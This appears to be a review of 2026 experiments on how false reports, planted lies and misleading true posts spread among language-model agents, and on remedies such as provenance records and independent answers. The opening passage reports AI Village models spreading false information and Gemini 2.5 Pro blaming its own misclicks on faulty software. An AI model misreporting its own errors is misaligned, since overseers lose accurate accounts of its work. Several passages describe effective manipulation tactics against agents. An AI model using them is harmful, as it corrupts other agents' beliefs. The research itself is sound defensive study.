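The conditions also keep changing. The organisers removed o3 for repeatedly spreading false information, and Tekofsky writes that the later GPT-5.2 had not invented resources the way o3 had. However, the loan episode involved models newer than o3. The Village also runs only one copy of each model, with memory built up over months. When Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed its own misclicks on faulty software, it wrote this explanation into its memory and came to expect more faults. Tekofsky does not know whether a fresh copy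 would have done the same.

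## Experiments on false reports among language-model agents

AI Village and Agents of Chaos showed that language-model agents can spread false reports, but not how often they do. Several experiments in 2026 measured the frequency under controlled conditions. They also tested the assumption behind many proposed safeguards that honest agents will not confirm a lie.

The plans for letting AI agents gossip rely on this assumption. Habiba and Khan suggest that each agent sign its messages, attach version numbers or timestamps, and limit how many new messages it forwards. Each agent would also keep a reputation score for each peer and treat a report as credible only after hearing it from *k* others. They expect that a single bad actor's rumour might not be confirmed this way, as long as few agents collude. In a follow-up, Khan and colleagues add version vectors but leave open how to apply them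 to the complex knowledge that AI agents exchange.

Reputation scores could also hold back corrections. Habiba and Khan would discount agents that often contradict the majority. A drone that is regularly the first to notice a reopened road contradicts the majority each time, so its reputation would fall even though its reports were correct.

Khan and colleagues describe two experiments, one with five machines in a factory and one with ten drones and ground robots after a disaster. One planned measure is the average age of an agent's information when it makes a decision. Their introduction mentions results, but they later say that they report none.

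### One false witness among five

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can piece together facts that no single agent has. They wrote 120 short stories in which an object moves three to five times between containers. Each of five agents sees only some of the moves and doesn't know where these fall in the whole sequence, but together the agents have enough information to work out where the object ends up. The agents exchange statements and then discuss the story for three rounds, giving a private answer at every stage. All five agents in a group ran on the same model (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5).

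No honest group had a majority for the right answer before its agents exchanged information, but 72.5% did by the end. This is good evidence that language-model agents can pool scattered facts, which is the main reason to let them communicate.

In a second version, one of the two agents that had seen the last move lied about it. A majority of the other four agents then chose the right answer in only 14.2% of groups. About half of the remaining groups settled on the liar's answer, and the rest reached no conclusion. Grok-4.5 did best in the honest version and worst in the one with a liar, so its skill at combining evidence did not protect it from the false report.

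A liar did most of its damage before the discussion started. After the agents had exchanged statements, most agents had the right answer in about 62% of honest groups, compared with 12% of groups with a liar. Discussion then raised the honest groups' figure by 11 percentage points, but in groups with a liar it mainly led uncertain agents to adopt wrong answers.

The second witness to the last move told the truth, and the other agents referred to its statement about as often as to the liar's. But about 71% of the other agents' statements endorsed the liar's answer, and only 25% endorsed the honest witness's.

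In the most damaging type of lie, the liar invents one more move after the object's last real one. This doesn't contradict the honest witness, who did see the object arrive in the right place. An agent that believes both reports will reasonably conclude that the honest witness's information is correct but out of date, and will accept the false report because it seems newer.

### Old reports presented as new

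Another type of lie in these stories uses stale information. The liar takes an early report of the object's location, which was true at the time, and claims to have received it after the last move. Groups recovered from this lie more often than from the others.

The agents had no version numbers to compare, so the experiment doesn't measure how much such numbers would help. Version checks would help most against the lie that did the least damage in these stories, which was making a report look newer. The liar could not do this if the original observer had signed the report with a time or a sequence number. But it could still invent an extra move and give it the highest number, and a version check would then lead every agent to prefer the false report.

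### After the liar leaves

Yan and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 groups in which the lying agent made its false statement and then left before the discussion. Only 37 of the 120 groups reached the right majority, compared with 93 when the same agent left without giving any information. The other four agents therefore had enough evidence without that witness, but a single false statement kept many groups from reaching the right majority.

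In the last round, 273 of the 480 honest agents still referred to the false statement, and 197 of them accepted its answer. An agent that looked for confirmation would have found many honest peers that supported the false answer.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for agents with memories and a shared web, and compares it to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. Each group had five honest agents and one instructed to promote an invented claim. In each of ten rounds, every agent searched a small simulated web, read its neighbours' messages, judged the claim and updated its private memory. The promoter published a supporting article every round, and so did any honest agent that accepted the claim.

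The 540 claims ranged from the ordinary, such as a new member joining a pop group, to the impossible. Yu and colleagues tested ten models. These are the results for five of them when every agent could message every other:

| Model | Accepts the claim when asked alone | Accepts it after ten rounds | All five honest agents accept it | All five would accept it if they decided independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
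| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 85.6% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 47.5% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 45.6% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 32.5% | 0.5% |

The last column raises the acceptance rate after ten rounds to the fifth power. The real groups agreed far more often than that, so the agents were nearly always right or wrong together. If one GPT-5.5 agent accepts a false claim, the chance that the other four accept it too is

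47.5 / 52.3 ≈ 91%.

The figure for Claude Opus 5 is 97%. A rule requiring confirmation from four peers would therefore have stopped fewer than one in ten of these false beliefs. The agents agreed partly because some claims are easier to believe, but also because they searched the same web and found the same articles.

Accepting such a claim is sometimes reasonable. A person who read several articles about a new band member, and none that denied it, would probably believe them too. But the four Qwen models also accepted an average of 82% of the impossible claims.

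The articles mattered much more than the conversation. Yu and colleagues tested each channel separately with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B:

| What the agents could use | Acceptance |
|---|---|
| Web search only | 85.0% |
| Messages from other agents only | 27.5% |
| Private memory only | 6.6% |
| All three | 84.4% |

In a separate test, Qwen3-8B accepted 88% of claims even when only one of its ten search results was a fabricated article.

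After the promoter was removed halfway through, acceptance of the claim moved by less than one percentage point over the next five rounds, at every level of plausibility in the two small models tested. The claim no longer needed promoting because the articles were still on the web and the agents still had their memories.

### True posts, unsupported conclusions

Agents can also reach an unsupported conclusion from reports that are all true, as Hu, He and colleagues found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026). They took 1,090 Twitter rumours about six news events. For each rumour, a language model selected true material, arranged it into posts that hinted at the rumour without stating it, and put these in a social media feed. Other agents read the feed, reported what they thought had happened, and then judged whether the feed supported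 the rumour.

In one case, posts about the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* placed a police officer near the scene at the start and later reported his death. The agents concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In another, a post about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned 13 people, and the agents took this as the number of hostages.

Hu and colleagues tested 14 models from four families, and 12 accepted more than 65% of the rumours. No single post in the feed established a rumour, though a rumour could still be true.

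An agent can draw a false conclusion from true reports, and none of the checks on individual reports would catch the error. Suppose one drone sees rubble on East Road at nine, and another sees an ambulance turn back there at ten. Both reports are true, signed and correctly dated. An agent may conclude from them that East Road was still blocked at ten, but the ambulance may have turned back because of a new call.

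Habiba and Khan suggest that agents could attach a confidence level to the information they pass on. That would not have helped much here. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the model reported a confidence of 0.8 or more and then accepted the rumour in at least half of the runs. Asking two small models to reason step by step made them accept more rumours.

Hu and colleagues then tried two ways of combining the verdicts of five separate runs. With a majority vote, the different groups of models accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours. They also gave the five reports and the original feed to another language model acting as judge, which accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

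Voting works only if most voters are usually right. If five agents each accept an unsupported rumour 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority accepts it

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84%

of the time, which is worse than asking one agent. The actual figures were closer to the 70% that one would expect if all five runs gave the same answer. So the five verdicts were worth little more than one.

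### Why agents agree

The experiments suggest three reasons why agents agree when they are wrong. They may rely on the same source, as with the articles on Yu and colleagues' web or AI Village's nonexistent contact list. Similar training may lead them to make the same mistaken inference, as in the *Charlie Hebdo* case. They may also copy one another. In all three cases, the errors share a cause, so extra confirmations add little evidence.

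In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied copying with a task that has no right answer. Each agent chose four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, the agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. The experiment used 13 models and 168,480 agents, with one model per group.

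Seeing the counts changed every model's recommendations. Groups with the same model and songs also ended up with different favourites, depending on what the first few agents had chosen. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted those of the roughly 690 later agents better than the songs' appeal to agents that saw no counts did.

A well-known 2006 experiment found similar herding among people, but in 15 of its 16 groups with visible counts, later choices moved back towards what people chose on their own. The language models showed no consistent return of this kind. The comparison is rough because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents only read lyrics. Reasoning models copied less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was sorted by popularity.

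Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) show in *POIROT* how copying can make a group less accurate. They gave every agent access to the log of a session in which something had gone wrong, then had the agents vote on which part of the system had caused the problem. They varied what else happened before the vote, using three models and three sets of cases.

When agents read one another's assessments before voting, unanimous votes became more common in all nine combinations of model and case set. The share of unanimous cases rose from between 0% and 39% to between 30% and 79%. The effect on accuracy was largest in a simulated trading firm with twelve agents. These are the shares of its cases in which the group named the right culprit:

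| Model | Each agent writes its own assessment, then votes | Agents also read the others' assessments | Agents also question one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85% | 36% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83% | 34% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67% | 54% | 50% |

For two of the models, reading the other agents' assessments cut accuracy by 49 percentage points. The sessions contained a striking but harmless oddity, a data feed that reported financial results from the future. Most agents mentioned it but usually named the real culprit when they voted on their own. After reading that many others had flagged the analyst who used the feed, they added that analyst to their votes. The analyst then received as much support as the culprit, and the group often blamed the analyst instead.

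The other two sets of cases had no such distraction, and reading the assessments made no significant difference to accuracy. In one set, the share of GPT-OSS 120B's individual votes that were exactly right rose from 20% to 36% after the agents read the assessments. But the group's accuracy hardly changed, because the agents now made the same mistakes and could no longer correct one another.

### Answering before seeing the others

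The simplest remedy is to have agents commit to an answer before they see the other agents' answers. In the *POIROT* experiments, this was the only arrangement that beat a single outside model in all nine combinations. Letting the agents question one another afterwards cost more and never significantly improved on it.

But in Yan and colleagues' stories, agents that answered on their own almost never knew where the object was, because each had only part of the evidence. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' agents all had the log, so they could offer one another little except opinions. The contrast suggests that agents should share observations freely but keep their conclusions private until everyone has answered. A drone, for example, would report "rubble at the north end at nine, seen by my camera", and each receiver would decide for itself whether the road was blocked.

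*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) compared discussion with independent answers when no agent was lying. Groups of three agents answered questions on common sense, morality and general knowledge. Some of the agents also received a passage with false information, which they had no reason to suspect. The agents either debated before deciding or answered separately, in which case the majority answer was chosen.

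When one of the three agents had read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than separate answers. On moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 percentage points worse for all three models, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others, whereas a simple vote would have overruled it. When two or all three agents had read the passage, debate was up to 24 points better for two of the models but helped the third only on some tasks. These figures probably overstate the usual harm, because the researchers used only passages that two of the three models, acting as judges, had both found to support the wrong answer.

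Agents that disagreed with a misinformed agent were no more likely to adopt its answer than when they disagreed with any other agent. But misinformed agents disagreed with their peers much more often, so they had more chances to persuade them. Others adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. Where the final speaker decides for the group, changing the order would be an easy precaution.

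### Warnings and corrections

Becker and colleagues used a single sentence to warn agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points with voting, and by up to 28 when the last speaker's answer counted. When the passage was true, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy under voting.

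A similar reminder had much less effect in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Telling honest agents to think independently and judge the evidence reduced acceptance of false claims only from 84.4% to 79.7%. One likely reason is that Becker and colleagues' agents could often answer the question from prior knowledge once they distrusted the passage, while Yu and colleagues' agents had no prior knowledge of the invented product or band member to check the claim against. A drone that receives a report about a road it has never observed also has no prior knowledge to check it against.

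Yu and colleagues tested three other remedies on the same model, Qwen3-8B:

| Remedy | Acceptance of the false claim | All five agents accept it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Label the original web pages as official | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Publish articles that refute the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Send a correction to every honest agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The official labels could hardly have worked, because Yu and colleagues had made sure that the original pages did not mention the invented subject, so none of them contradicted the claim. Labelling pages as official helps an agent decide which to trust, but only if those pages cover the question.

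Sending a correction to every agent worked best, though more than a quarter of them still accepted the claim. This method requires a sender who knows the truth, can reach every agent and has their trust, but a peer-to-peer network is meant to work without such a sender. A rescue dispatcher could send corrections, but only for roads that somebody had checked again.

### Going back to the evidence

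If agents mislead one another by repeating conclusions, access to the original reports is not enough to correct them. Hu and colleagues' judge had the whole feed and still accepted most of the rumours. Their more successful method checks whether each post, if accurate, would establish the claim or only make it more plausible. The system raises an alarm when the posts strongly promote a claim but none of them establishes it.

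Giving the agents this assessment improved their decisions in all four models tested, by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The alarm went off for 91% of the feeds built to suggest a rumour and for 4% of ordinary feeds about the same events.

The check can also flag well-founded claims. When Hu and colleagues built persuasive feeds around claims that were not rumours, the system found a post that established the claim in only 39% of the feeds. It judges each post separately, so it can't recognise a conclusion that follows only from several posts together. In Yan and colleagues' stories, no single statement proves where the object ended up, so the check would flag the right answer as well as the wrong one.

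Yan and colleagues instead had three observers, who had seen none of the moves, read the discussion after it finished. A majority of the observers chose the liar's answer in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the agents who had taken part. The observers were right in 32 runs and the participants in 31. When observers joined the discussion, wrong majorities fell by 90%, but right ones also became less common. The observers tended to go back to the original statements, which made them more cautious, but they could not tell which witness was lying because the statements didn't contain that information.

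Yan and colleagues recommend that systems separate first-hand evidence from repetition and record where each report came from, but they did not test such a record. A provenance record would show when several agents were repeating one witness, which would stop other agents from counting them as independent sources. If two witnesses disagreed, it would not show which one was right.

Timing also matters. Becker and colleagues added an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed up to a quarter of the final answers but never improved accuracy, and on moral questions it made two of the models 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate. The researchers note that the list arrived after the agents had stated their solutions.

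### Mixing models and changing the network

Using different models could make errors more independent, but none of these experiments tested a group of honest agents running on different models. Becker et al. and Hashemi et al. both list mixed groups as an open question.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, posts written by one model misled all 14 others, so a group of different models might still have made the same mistake. Becker and colleagues had each of their three models write false passages, then tested the passages on all three. They found little sign that a model was especially vulnerable to its own writing.

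Yu and colleagues also varied the promoter's model. On a sample of 100 claims, they had the small Qwen3-8B promote false claims to honest agents that all ran on another model. Claude Opus 5 agents accepted 10% of them, compared with 47% in the main experiment, where the promoter also ran on Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.5 agents accepted 31% instead of 52%, but Llama-3.1-8B agents accepted 81% instead of 65%. A weaker model may be less convincing to a stronger one, so these results do not show that mixing models in itself protects a group.

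Changing which agents could talk to each other had little effect on how many finally accepted a claim. Yu and colleagues compared a fully connected group with a branching tree and with two loosely linked communities. For most models, acceptance differed by only a few percentage points, but for Claude Opus 5 it was 47% in the fully connected group and 34% in the two communities. The two communities also settled sooner. With the Qwen models, the last agent to accept a claim did so after an average of 3.7 rounds in the two communities and 5.1 in the fully connected group, where more conflicting messages may have slowed agents down.

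This was a weak test of whether network shape can contain a false report, because every agent could find the promoter's articles on the shared web. Dividing the agents into communities blocked only their messages, which mattered less than the web. Drones with short-range radios and no shared map would depend much more on who their neighbours were.
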